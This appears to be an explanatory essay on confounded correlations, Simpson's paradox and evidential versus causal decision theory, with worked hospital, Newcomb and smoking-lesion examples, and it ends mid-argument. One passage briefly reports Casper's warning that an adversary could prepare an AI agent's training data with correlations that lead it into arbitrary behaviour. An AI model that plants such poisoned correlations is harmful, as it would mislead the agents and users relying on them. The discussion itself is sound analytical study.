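# Agents that act on confounded correlations in Newcomb-like decision problems

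## How a confounder can reverse a correlation

A confounder is a factor that influences both an action and its outcome, and so creates a correlation between them that doesn't come from the action's effect on the outcome. For example, patients on a strong drug may die more often than patients without it because doctors keep the drug for the sickest. An agent that picks the action with the best recorded outcomes can therefore pick the worse one. This is true whether the agent is a doctor, a hospital's treatment protocol or a program trained on logs of other people's decisions.

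Philosophers have argued since 1969 about a related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's action is also correlated with a good outcome that it does not cause, but people who act on the correlation end up richer. Blanket rules to ignore or to follow such correlations therefore both look doubtful. Much of the work on the subject, in decision theory and machine learning, tries to establish which correlations an agent can rely on when it chooses.

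### The treatment example

An invented hospital makes the mechanism easy to check by hand. Half of its patients are severe cases and half are mild. The doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. A severe patient recovers with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.4 if untreated, a mild patient with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if untreated. The treatment therefore adds ten percentage points for everybody. With 1,000 patients the hospital's records look like this:

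| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Treated patients do better in both of the upper rows but worse in the bottom row. This happens because most treated patients have severe cases, most untreated patients have mild ones, and severity affects recovery more than the treatment does.

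Write *a* for the action (treating or not), *y* for the outcome (recovery) and *c* for the confounder (severity). Conditioning on an action means updating one's beliefs on the fact that the action occurred, including whatever that fact indicates about its causes. The result is the conditional probability P(y | a), which is an average over the values of the confounder:

P(y | a) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c | a)

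The weights P(c | a) are the shares of severe and mild patients among those who received action a. Four in five treated patients are severe, so recovery among the treated is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. One in five untreated patients is severe, so recovery among the untreated is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Intervening is a different operation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, describes a situation as a set of separate mechanisms, one for each variable. In the hospital, one mechanism makes patients severe or mild, a second (the doctors' judgment) turns severity into a decision about treatment, and a third turns severity and treatment into recovery or its absence. To intervene on the action is to delete the mechanism that normally sets it, put a fixed value in its place, and leave the other mechanisms alone. The usual notation today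 is do(a). If the hospital's director orders treatment for everyone, the fact that a given patient gets it no longer carries any information about how ill that patient is, and the weights go back to the shares in the whole population:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c)

The recovery rate is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70 if everyone gets the treatment and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 if nobody does. The two formulas differ only in their last factor, but replacing P(c | a) with P(c) moves treatment from the lower recovery rate (0.58 against 0.72) to the higher one (0.70 against 0.60).

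### When the reversal happens

The observed gap between treated and untreated patients, 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14, splits into two parts. One is the effect of the treatment, 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10. The remainder, −0.24, is a selection term, which measures how far the two groups differed in their prospects before anyone treated them. For any action a₁ compared with an alternative a₀,

observed gap = effect + selection, where

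selection = Σ_c P(y | a₁, c) [P(c | a₁) − P(c)] − Σ_c P(y | a₀, c) [P(c | a₀) − P(c)]

In a reversal, the action that looks better in observed data is worse under intervention. This happens exactly when the effect and the selection term have opposite signs and the selection term is larger in absolute value.

In the hospital example, the selection term simplifies because severity lowers the chance of recovery by 0.4 with or without treatment. The term equals −0.4 times the difference in the share of severe patients between the treated and untreated groups: −0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.24. It would be zero if severity made no difference to recovery or if the doctors ignored it. The record makes the treatment look harmful only if the difference in shares exceeds 0.25. If the doctors had treated 62.5% of the severe patients and 37.5% of the mild ones, both groups would have recovered at a rate of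 65%, and the treatment would have looked useless even though it helps everyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) points out that a pooled rate must lie between the lowest and highest of the rates that go into it. So if the worst subgroup under one action does better than the best subgroup under the other, no mixture of patients can reverse the order. In the example, the treated rates run from 0.5 to 0.9 and the untreated rates from 0.4 to 0.8. When the ranges overlap in this way, some choice of group sizes will always produce a reversal.

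It is harder to say how often reversals happen in practice. The same entry reports simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which the probability of a reversal was at most about 3% in randomly generated tables. That gives little reassurance about an agent that learns from records of deliberate choices, because those choices aren't random. Doctors are right to treat severe cases first, but the more consistently they do so, the worse their treatment will look in the records.

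### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call the pattern in the table Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described related effects around 1900. Strictly, the paradox requires that an association in the whole population vanish or change sign in every subgroup. In the encyclopedia's example, Italy's case fatality rate early in the Covid-19 pandemic was higher than China's overall but lower in every age group.

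A confounder can also make a harmful treatment look helpful. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, works through a table of 80 patients in which 50% of those who took a drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Among men, 60% recovered with the drug and 70% without it. Among women, 20% recovered with it and 30% without it. The drug hurts both sexes but looks good overall because men, who recover more often with or without it, are also more likely to take it.

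Using the pooled figures to decide on treatment leads to absurdity. A doctor in the invented hospital who knows whether a patient's case is severe or mild should treat the patient either way. But a doctor who hasn't looked at the chart and relies on the pooled figures should withhold treatment, as if not knowing the severity made the drug harmful. Melvin Novick, who with Dennis Lindley brought the problem back to statisticians' attention around 1980, called this kind of conclusion ridiculous.

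The pooled figures are still correct for prediction. An insurer who learns only that a stranger got the treatment should put the chance of recovery at 58%, since the stranger is probably a severe case. The mistake is using that number to choose a treatment. A theorem of Pearl's supports the intuition that no treatment can help each group and harm the whole. If an action raises the probability of an event in every subpopulation and does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes, it also raises the probability in the whole population. The treatment does not make anyone severe or mild, so this condition holds, and the doctors should act on the separate figures.

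### Why the table cannot settle which figures to use

The proviso matters because the right comparison depends on what the rows represent. If they represented high and low blood pressure a week after the decision to treat, instead of severity on arrival, the same numbers would mean that the treatment raises the share of patients with high blood pressure, which is bad for recovery, from 20% to 80%. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would then hide the main thing the treatment does to them. If nothing influences both treatment and recovery, the bottom row would be the causal comparison, and it would show that the treatment lowers the recovery rate from 72% to 58%.

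The counts are identical in the two stories, but the right decisions are opposite. No statistical test of these counts could distinguish the stories, even with a larger sample, because either causal structure can generate exactly the same data. Distinguishing them requires knowing that severity comes before treatment and influences it, while the later blood pressure is one of treatment's results.

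Pearl shows that comparing like with like on everything that precedes the action can also mislead. A factor may precede the treatment and influence neither treatment nor recovery, yet have two hidden causes, one that also affects treatment and another that also affects recovery. These causes are unrelated in the population at large, but they become related among people who share the same value of the factor, just as two fair coin tosses become related once someone reports that at least one landed tails. Separating patients by this factor therefore creates a misleading correlation where there was none. Pearl also gives a causal diagram in which the apparent effect can reverse each time an analyst adjusts for one more of five factors.

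The rule that works is the back-door criterion, which Pearl set out in the 1995 paper. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion for an action and an outcome if

1. no variable in Z is an effect of the action, direct or indirect, and
2. Z blocks every path between action and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action.

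Such a path is called a back door because it enters the action through the action's causes. Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path through it, but a common effect already blocks the path through it unless someone holds that effect, or anything it influences, fixed. When Z satisfies both conditions, P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z), so an analyst can compute the effect of an intervention from observational records alone. In the hospital, severity meets both conditions, and the formula gives 0.70 and 0.60.

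Now suppose nobody recorded severity, so the analyst has only the bottom row. Half of the patients took the treatment, and 58% of them recovered. Anywhere from none to all of the other half might have recovered with treatment, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.79. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.36 to 0.86 if nobody were treated. The true rates, 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without, fall inside these ranges, but so do pairs of rates in which recovery is lower with treatment.

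An agent can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect despite a hidden confounder such as severity. Pearl's front-door criterion allows this if the treatment works only through a recorded intermediate, such as the level of the drug in the blood, and severity influences that level only through the decision to treat. Otherwise the agent needs an experiment or more knowledge of how the records were produced.

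### Two rules for choosing

The two ways of computing a probability correspond to two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of picking the action whose being taken would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of picking the action that one expects to bring about the best outcome, whatever the action merely indicates. If u(a, y) is how much the agent values outcome y together with having done a, then

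EDT: choose a to maximise Σ_y P(y | a) u(a, y)

CDT: choose a to maximise Σ_y P(y | do(a)) u(a, y)

The evidential formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work. Brad Armendt writes it as a sum of the values of an action's possible consequences, each weighted by its probability given the action. The causal formula has several versions. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent *were* to act. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis instead considered each possible setting of everything the agent cannot influence, calculated the action's value in each setting, and weighted those values by the settings' unconditional probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats these versions as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold. In the hospital example, where severity is what the doctor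 cannot influence, Skyrms's version is the adjustment formula.

If recovery is worth 1 and its absence 0, and the agent takes the hospital's frequencies as its own beliefs, an agent that follows EDT withholds the treatment (expected utility 0.72 versus 0.58) and an agent that follows CDT gives it (0.70 versus 0.60). The assumption about beliefs matters because the probabilities in both formulas are the agent's degrees of belief about its own case. An EDT agent that has read the patient's chart also conditions on severity, and so gives the treatment.

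### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made the two theories famous, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If it forecast that the player would take only the opaque box, it put the $1,000,000 inside; otherwise, it left the box empty. The player knows all this.

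| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of a player who is 95% confident in the forecast. Taking one box has an evidential value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has a value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Under EDT the player takes one box, and would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. Under CDT the probability that the box holds the million is the same for both choices, because the box is already full or empty, so taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more.

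The split used for the hospital also applies here. The observed gap of 899,000 in favour of taking one box is the sum of the effect of taking one box, −1,000, and the selection term, +900,000. This is an extreme reversal by the definition above.

People who would take one box point out that nearly everyone who did so left with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Their opponents reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box, whatever it contained, and wanted the player to do well would recommend taking both, and that the player can work this out without such a friend.

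Schwarz's book also raises an awkward consequence for EDT. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the player pays 100,000. An evidential player who sees the contents will take both boxes, because the choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. The predictor would have foreseen this, so refusing to pay is a sign that the box is empty, and the player pays a large sum to avoid free information. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one, so the debate over Newcomb's problem remains open.

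A problem is Newcomb-like when the action is correlated with a relevant state of the world that it does not cause. The conflict arises from "an inferior act's correlation with a good state that it does not causally promote", according to the encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory. Such a problem need not involve a predictor. Two prisoners who reason alike and must each confess or stay silent face one, because each prisoner's silence is evidence of the other's but does not cause it. A smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer also faces one, as does a doctor in the invented hospital who cannot see the charts.

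### Whether the correlation survives a new way of choosing

The hospital and the boxes fit one definition, but they differ in a way that several philosophers have tried to pin down. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) argues that cases with a common cause, such as a gene that influences choices, match a predictor who guarantees the forecast by interfering with the decision, not one who truly foresees it. According to that paper, the two theories, properly qualified, disagree only about the predictor who foresees. In a proposal that Schwarz discusses, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argue instead that everyone should use the evidential formula and that the dispute is over whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. Reuben Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, accepts that framework and concludes that neither theory is right in all settings, because some agents should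 regard their decisions as interventions, some should think they cannot intervene, and others should be unsure.

For an agent that learns, the useful question is about its policy, the rule, possibly random, that determines what it does given what it observes. If the hospital's director reads the bottom row of the table and adopts a policy of treating nobody, hoping for 72% recovery, only 60% of patients will recover. The 72% depended on which patients the doctors chose to leave untreated, and the correlation disappears when the new policy replaces their choices. If a player settles on taking one box before the predictor makes the forecast, the million will be there about 95 times in 100, as it was for earlier players who took one box, because the forecast depends on the player's policy. Many causal decision theorists accept this. They agree that a person who expects to meet the predictor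 should cultivate a disposition to take one box, but they still hold that taking both is the rational act once the forecast is made.

An agent cannot tell from the payoffs which situation it is in. A predictor could know only where each player was born and still have been right 95% of the time, because people from one region nearly always take one box and people from another nearly always take both. The payoff table and the record of past winnings could be the same as before. But this predictor forecasts "both boxes" for everyone from the second region, so a player from there who takes only one box will always find it empty.

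## Evidential choice from population statistics

An agent that follows EDT needs to know how likely each outcome is given each action it might take. The easiest source of these probabilities is a record of what other people did and what happened to them. In the hospital case, an agent that relied on the records withheld a treatment that helps everyone. Critics of EDT attribute mistakes like this to the decision rule, while its defenders say the agent was wrong to treat facts about other people as facts about itself.

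*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general form for such decisions. The agent takes one action, observes one outcome and receives whatever that outcome is worth to it. The environment also has a hidden state, which the agent cannot see when it decides but which may influence both the decision and the outcome. An agent that follows EDT and adopts the population's frequencies as its own beliefs goes through three steps for each action:

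1. It keeps only the records of people who took that action.
2. It works out what share of those people had each outcome.
3. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its share and adds up the results.

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. None of these steps uses the hidden state, but step 1 changes the mix of hidden states in the remaining records.

### The smoking lesion

The standard example is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer, and this alone explains why smokers get cancer more often. (The statistician Ronald Fisher once suggested a common cause of this kind for the real correlation. The evidence that smoking does cause cancer is now overwhelming.)

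Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of the carriers 80% smoke, and of everyone else 20%. Cancer has a probability of 0.8 with the lesion and 0.05 without it, whether or not the person smokes. In a population of 1,000:

| | Smokers | Of whom with cancer | Non-smokers | Of whom with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 160 | 128 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| No lesion | 160 | 8 (5%) | 640 | 32 (5%) |
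| All | 320 | 136 (42.5%) | 680 | 64 (9.4%) |

Suppose a person values smoking at +10 and cancer at −100, and doesn't know whether they have the lesion. Half of smokers have it, compared with about 6% of non-smokers. If the person's beliefs match the bottom row, then under EDT smoking is worth 10 − 100 × 0.425 = −32.5 and abstaining is worth −100 × 0.094 = −9.4. The person therefore abstains, and would smoke only if the pleasure of smoking were worth more than 33.1.

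An intervention on smoking leaves the chance of having the lesion at 20%. The chance of cancer is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 whatever the person does. Under CDT, smoking is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and abstaining is worth −20, so the person smokes. Smoking is also worth 10 more than abstaining in each of the upper rows, with −70 against −80 for a carrier and +5 against −5 for anyone else.

Nobody would gain if the whole population followed the evidential advice. With the habits in the table, the average person ends up with −16.8. If all 1,000 people stopped smoking, 200 would still get cancer, not the 94 expected from the non-smokers' rate, and the average would fall to −20.

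### Whether the frequencies fit the agent

To turn a population frequency into a degree of belief about its own case, an agent has to pick a reference class, the group whose frequencies it takes to apply to itself. That group could be everyone who abstains, or only those who abstain because they have read about the lesion and calculated expected utilities. The second group is much smaller and may have a different cancer rate.

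Belonging to a broad group can be evidence for something even when belonging to a narrower group inside it is not. Learning that a die has landed on an even number doubles the probability of a four, from 1/6 to 1/3, but learning that it has landed on two rules out a four. Similarly, most non-smokers in the table abstain because they have no lesion pushing them to smoke, so their abstaining is evidence that they don't have the lesion. Someone who would love to smoke and abstains only because of the table may be as likely as anyone else to have it.

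The doubt grows if everyone follows EDT. If everyone in a population knows the table, doesn't know their own lesion status, and takes the table's frequencies as their own probabilities, then nobody smokes, and smoking is not correlated with the lesion in that population. The smokers in the original table must therefore decide in some other way or know more about themselves. It is hard to see why an evidential agent should treat their cancer rate as its own.

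The agent can give the correlation some weight and still smoke. Since the lesion raises the chance of cancer by 75 percentage points, smoking is the better choice under EDT unless it raises the probability of having the lesion by more than 13.3 points. In the table, it raises that probability by 44.1 points. Suppose the agent thinks that either the table fits people who deliberate as it does or its choice carries no information about the lesion. If it also thinks its choice is not evidence about which of these is true, it will abstain only when its credence in the first is more than about 30%.

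Picking a narrower class doesn't always help. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. If the best action is worth 10, the inferior one is worth 8, and the damage lowers the value by 5, the agent values the best action at about 5 and takes the inferior one, as it expected to. The agent makes this mistake without using other people's records, because the misleading correlation is between its own action and what could cause it to take that action.

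The reference-class reply also has limits in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor has been right about people who deliberate exactly as the agent does, the correlation holds in that narrow class too, and an evidential agent still takes one box.

### A vaccine and a group of HIV patients

Contributors to an online forum argued over these points using two medical examples. A critic of EDT began with a vaccine that about 10% of a population had taken. Of the vaccinated, 25% caught the infection, compared with 10% of the unvaccinated. But the vaccine helped both of the groups that made up the population. It cut the infection rate from 11% to 9% in a large low-risk group and from 40% to 30% in a small high-risk group, whose members were more eager to get vaccinated. The critic called this Simpson's paradox and concluded that a parent following EDT would, absurdly, vaccinate a child known to be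 in either group but not a child whose group the parent did not know.

These figures are inconsistent, because the infection rate among all unvaccinated people has to lie between 11% and 40% and so cannot be 10%. The 25% rate among the vaccinated is possible if about 76% of them were high-risk. Another contributor corrected the example by assuming that 20% of the population and 85% of the vaccinated are high-risk, which makes the overall rates 26.9% with the vaccine and 14.7% without it. The reversal remains, so the error does not affect the argument.

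The same contributor denied that a sensible parent who follows evidential decision theory would be fooled. A parent who knows all these figures, and gives the child a 20% chance of being high-risk, should put the risk of infection at 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 13.2% with the vaccine and 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 16.8% without it, and so vaccinates. If the parent is instead 90% sure that the child is high-risk, the risk is still lower with the vaccine, at 27.9% compared with 37.1%.

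This calculation gets the right answer because it uses the same 20% chance of being high-risk whether or not the parent vaccinates. Someone who conditioned on vaccination as it occurs in the records would put that chance at 85% for a vaccinated child and about 13% for an unvaccinated one. Using 20% in both cases is justified only if the parent's decision does not depend on the child's group. That is plausible for a parent who doesn't know the group, but it is a belief about how the parent decides, and nobody could infer it from the infection rates.

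Other defenders of EDT generalized this reply. They argue that an agent that adopts the frequencies among people who took an action wrongly treats itself as a random draw from those people. The agent knows why it would be acting, and leaving this out introduces selection bias. In their view, once the agent corrects this faulty Bayesian update, the evidential formula leads to sensible choices. The diagnosis covers many of the stock objections to EDT. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists patients who avoid the doctor to reduce their chance of being seriously ill, and people who tamper with barometers to prevent storms. Both would be acting on correlations that exist only because other people see doctors when they feel ill and other barometers respond to air pressure.

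*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) describes a guessing game, devised by the mathematician Colin Blyth, in which the random-draw assumption is correct. In a hospital version of the game, the player chooses "treated" or "untreated", draws records at random until a patient of that kind turns up, and wins a dollar if that patient recovered. The player should choose "untreated", which has a 72% chance of winning against 58% for "treated", even though treated patients do better among both the severe and the mild cases. Most treated patients are severe cases, so the player's choice affects how ill the drawn patient is likely to be. A doctor's choice of treatment doesn't affect whether the patient is a severe case. An evidential agent that takes its probabilities straight from the records makes the doctor's choice as if it were playing Blyth's game.

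A different critic supplied the second medical example, a combination of drugs for HIV, to argue against the suggestion that the agent only needs more information about the patient. Doctors gave the drugs mostly to people who were already very sick, so patients who got them died more often, and nobody recorded the patients' underlying health. In the detailed version, a randomised trial determines who gets a first course of the drugs. Later, doctors use measurements of the patients' vital signs to decide who gets a second course. Underlying health influences both the vital signs and survival.

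Let *a₀* and *a₁* stand for the two treatment decisions, *l* for the vital signs and *y* for survival. Someone who conditions on both treatments gets

P(y | a₀, a₁) = Σ_l P(y | a₀, l, a₁) P(l | a₀, a₁)

The effect of ordering both treatments is

P(y | do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ_l P(y | a₀, l, a₁) P(l | a₀)

Statisticians call this second equation the g-formula. It differs from the conditional version only in taking its weights on the vital signs from everyone who had the same first course, rather than from the patients whom doctors selected for the second. Comparing patients with the same vital signs would not work either, because the vital signs are partly a result of the first course. So an analyst can find out whether the drugs save lives without observing underlying health, but only if they know what influenced what.

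This second critic asked for a derivation of the right answer that used EDT alone. Defenders replied that the request was misplaced because a decision theory takes probabilities as inputs, and estimating them is a job for statistics. They argued that people don't need a theory of rational choice to know to leave hamsters out of the records when deciding how to treat a person. The critic answered that if EDT may borrow whatever causal reasoning produces the right inputs, "EDT" no longer refers to a specific theory.

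This disagreement is partly about what a decision theory should take as input. The defenders are right that the HIV records are no objection to EDT if the input is a finished set of beliefs. But if the input is a description of a problem, including data, then EDT is incomplete, because joint frequencies don't contain the causal information that the g-formula needs. *Sequential Extensions* makes the same point formally, noting that the do-operator is undefined until someone specifies a causal graph.

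Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, sides with the critic. He distinguishes naive EDT, which uses conditional probabilities uncritically, from sophisticated EDT, which in effect holds confounders fixed before comparing actions. Sophisticated EDT gives the right answer in the smoking lesion problem, but Vassend argues that evidentialists must explain where their probabilities come from. If evidential and causal theorists can both justify their probabilities however they like, EDT and CDT no longer differ. He adds that people often lack precise probabilities and must reason to a decision without them, and that a full theory should both identify the rational act and explain why it is rational.

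Vassend's own example involves a computer that mostly works but sometimes freezes, and an owner who knows nothing about repairs. Leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, and tinkering will make it less likely, so the owner should leave it alone. Vassend argues that an evidential agent cannot accept both premises of this seemingly sound argument. Suppose, for example, that the owner gives some probability to each option. The overall probability that the computer works is then an average of its probabilities given tinkering and given leaving it alone, so it cannot equal one of these and exceed the other. An evidentialist could correctly reply that the conditional probabilities still favor leaving the computer alone, but the owner has only the two premises, not those probabilities.

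The defenders' reply is less useful to someone building an agent than to a philosopher. A person who deliberates can notice that the hospital's records describe other people's choices. If a program calculates conditional frequencies from a log and picks the action with the best one, it won't account for this difference unless its designers supply the missing knowledge or let it experiment.

### EDT's failures as cases of Simpson's paradox

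Casper (2020) also makes the comparison with Simpson's paradox in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a survey of weaknesses that advanced AI systems might have. He claims that EDT fails when a worse choice is correlated with a better outcome in the reference class to which the agent assigns itself. He describes these failures as forms of Simpson's paradox in which the missing variable is an unknown fact about the agent. That variable is the severity of the patient's condition in the hospital example and whether the agent has the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

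Casper's description fits the smoking lesion, where smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining for both carriers and non-carriers, but 23.1 less in the population as a whole. These figures alone cannot show that the evidential choice is mistaken, because the same figures would be an excellent reason to abstain if smoking caused the lesion. The critic who supplied the HIV example refused to call it a case of Simpson's paradox and said that the real problem was confounding. Casper's description therefore needs the condition that the agent's choice does not affect the unknown fact.

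Even with this proviso, it covers too much, because Newcomb's problem fits the same pattern. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whichever forecast the predictor made, but it is worth far less on average, and the agent does not affect the forecast. Casper judges decision theories by whether an agent that wants to maximise utility would commit to them in advance, and an agent that could commit before the forecast would commit to taking one box. So by his standard, EDT does well in some of these reversals.

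Casper also warns that an agent could be led into "arbitrary behavior" if it came to believe in certain correlations, perhaps because an adversary had prepared its training data. He offers no experiment, and the warning applies only to agents that assume the correlations in their data hold for their own choices. Bad data can mislead any learner, but a naive evidential agent has the peculiar weakness that accurate data can mislead it too. The table for the smoking lesion, for example, has no errors and even records who has the lesion. Casper grants that an agent able to observe its own urges may escape this example (the tickle defence), though not a variant called XOR blackmail.

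### Decisions as interventions

Pearl thinks the evidential formula uses the wrong probability. In *The Sure-Thing Principle* he defends an amended form of a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win an election, and also if he knew they would lose. Savage concluded that he should buy it even if he doesn't know who will win.

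Richard Jeffrey, the founder of EDT, found an exception to the sure-thing principle. Suppose that buying the property would help a candidate for mayor who would be a disaster for the city. The purchase could then be a good idea after the election, whoever won, but a terrible one before it. Jeffrey therefore limited the principle to cases in which the states are independent of the acts. Pearl considers this far too strict, since it excludes every case in which certain kinds of people are more likely to seek treatment. He argues that it is enough to exclude cases in which the act *causes* a change in the probability of the states. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is correlated with the lesion but doesn't cause it, so the principle applies under Pearl's restriction but not under Jeffrey's. Under Pearl's version, the person should smoke.

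According to Pearl, Jeffrey could not draw this distinction because he insisted on staying within probability theory, where an act is just another event to condition on. In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl uses P(y | do(x)) instead, and claims that research on causal inference has settled the debate.

Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* is more favorable to evidentialists. It proposes that both camps use the evidential formula, based on a distinction between an event E and an event I, which is an action to bring E about. Glymour and Meek think much of the dispute arises because one camp conditions on E and the other on I. Stern quotes them as writing that the difference between the camps "does not turn on any difference in normative principles".

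Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this. It rests on the causal Markov condition, an axiom which says, roughly, that two variables in a complete causal diagram are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or someone has already conditioned on one of their common effects. If the diagram for the smoking lesion includes a variable for the person's decision, with an arrow into smoking and no arrows coming in, then the decision shares no cause with the lesion, and the probability of the lesion given a decision to smoke is the ordinary 0.2. Jeffrey's own formula then gives −10 for deciding to smoke and −20 for deciding to abstain. It gives the evidential scores of −32.5 and −9.4 if the diagram instead has an arrow from the lesion to the decision and the population's frequencies describe that arrow.

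### Choices that have causes

An evidentialist can reply that the arrow from the lesion to the decision belongs in the graph. A decision is an event in the brain, and it has causes like any other event. If the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by influencing what they decide.

Schwarz presses this objection in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. He points out that having a real choice is different from being able to intervene in the technical sense, which requires a cause of the action that is independent of its other causes. Suppose that a player's disposition fully determines whether they take one box, and that Newcomb's predictor makes mistakes only because its evidence about this disposition is imperfect. No intervention is possible, yet the player still has a decision to make. The same is true of robots, which few people believe have the kind of free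 will that could override every prior cause. Where independent causes do exist, they may not be things the player does. For example, random electrical fluctuations in a player's muscles could count as interventions on which box the player takes.

Stern argues, in the interventionists' defense, that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the diagram. On this view, people facing the predictor may be almost sure that their choice is not genuine, but they should still decide as if it were. This is consistent, but it has a serious drawback in the smoking lesion. The person has to disregard the possibility that the lesion affects their decision, although the story is about a lesion that affects what people do.

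Even a true intervention may not remove every misleading correlation. Schwarz, building on an observation of Stern's, imagines an agent that is unsure of the underlying chances. On one hypothesis, the agent's intervention and a good outcome each have a chance of 0.9. On the other, each has a chance of 0.1. The two are independent on both hypotheses, which the agent considers equally likely, so the good outcome has a probability of 0.5. But the intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the good outcome given the intervention is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that conditions on its own intervention would pay for this increase, even though intervening does not raise the chance of the good outcome on either hypothesis.

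Stern adds a case in which the agent already knows about an effect of its action. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies of smokers survive more often than other underweight babies, because low weight without smoking is often caused by a genetic condition. Taking up smoking would now be evidence against the genetic condition, even if her decision were a perfect intervention, but it would do nothing to prevent the condition.

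To handle the uncertain agent, Stern proposes that a choice is genuine only if the objective chances favour none of the options. The intervention would then be equally likely on both of Schwarz's hypotheses, so it would be evidence for neither. Stern argues that this view would solve the problems with Glymour and Meek's proposal, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

Schwarz prefers to do without interventions and returns to Lewis and Skyrms's version of CDT, which averages an action's value over the possible settings of whatever the agent cannot influence. For the smoker, who either has the lesion or doesn't, this gives 0.2 × (−70) + 0.8 × 5 = −10 for smoking and 0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × (−5) = −20 for abstaining. These are the causal scores, calculated without assuming that the decision came from outside the causal order.

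The dispute cannot be entirely about whether an intervention occurs. Suppose followers of CDT and EDT both accept that the lesion influences deliberation, so that a person who decides to smoke after studying the table is as likely to be a carrier as any other smoker. They then agree on the causal diagram and agree that such a person should expect cancer with a probability of 42.5%. A follower of CDT will still smoke, because smoking is better whether or not they have the lesion, while a follower of EDT will abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they will get cancer.

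## Whether self-knowledge removes the misleading correlation

In the smoking lesion problem, an evidential agent gives up smoking only if its own choice to smoke would be evidence that it has the lesion. Many defenders of EDT deny that it would be. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably does so by making them want to, and people usually know what they want before they choose. On this view, the urge to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, and acting on the urge provides no further evidence.

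### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument in the early 1980s. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) traces the argument's name to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player feels a tickle if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. A player who has noticed whether the tickle is there learns nothing more about the box from choosing. Most agents get no such signal, but Eells thought they could know their own beliefs and desires, and that a common cause could influence their actions only through these.

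Let *t* stand for an agent's inclination, the action it is about to take before it deliberates, together with the beliefs and desires behind it. With *a*, *y* and *c* for action, outcome and confounder as before, the argument has three steps:

1. The confounder influences the action only through the inclination. Among people with the same inclination, those with and without the lesion are therefore equally likely to smoke: P(a | t, c) = P(a | t).
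2. By Bayes' theorem, P(c | a, t) = P(a | t, c) P(c | t) / P(a | t). Given step 1, this equals P(c | t), so an agent that knows its inclination learns nothing about the lesion from its action.
3. If the inclination has no separate effect on the outcome, then P(y | a, t) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c | a, t) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c | t).

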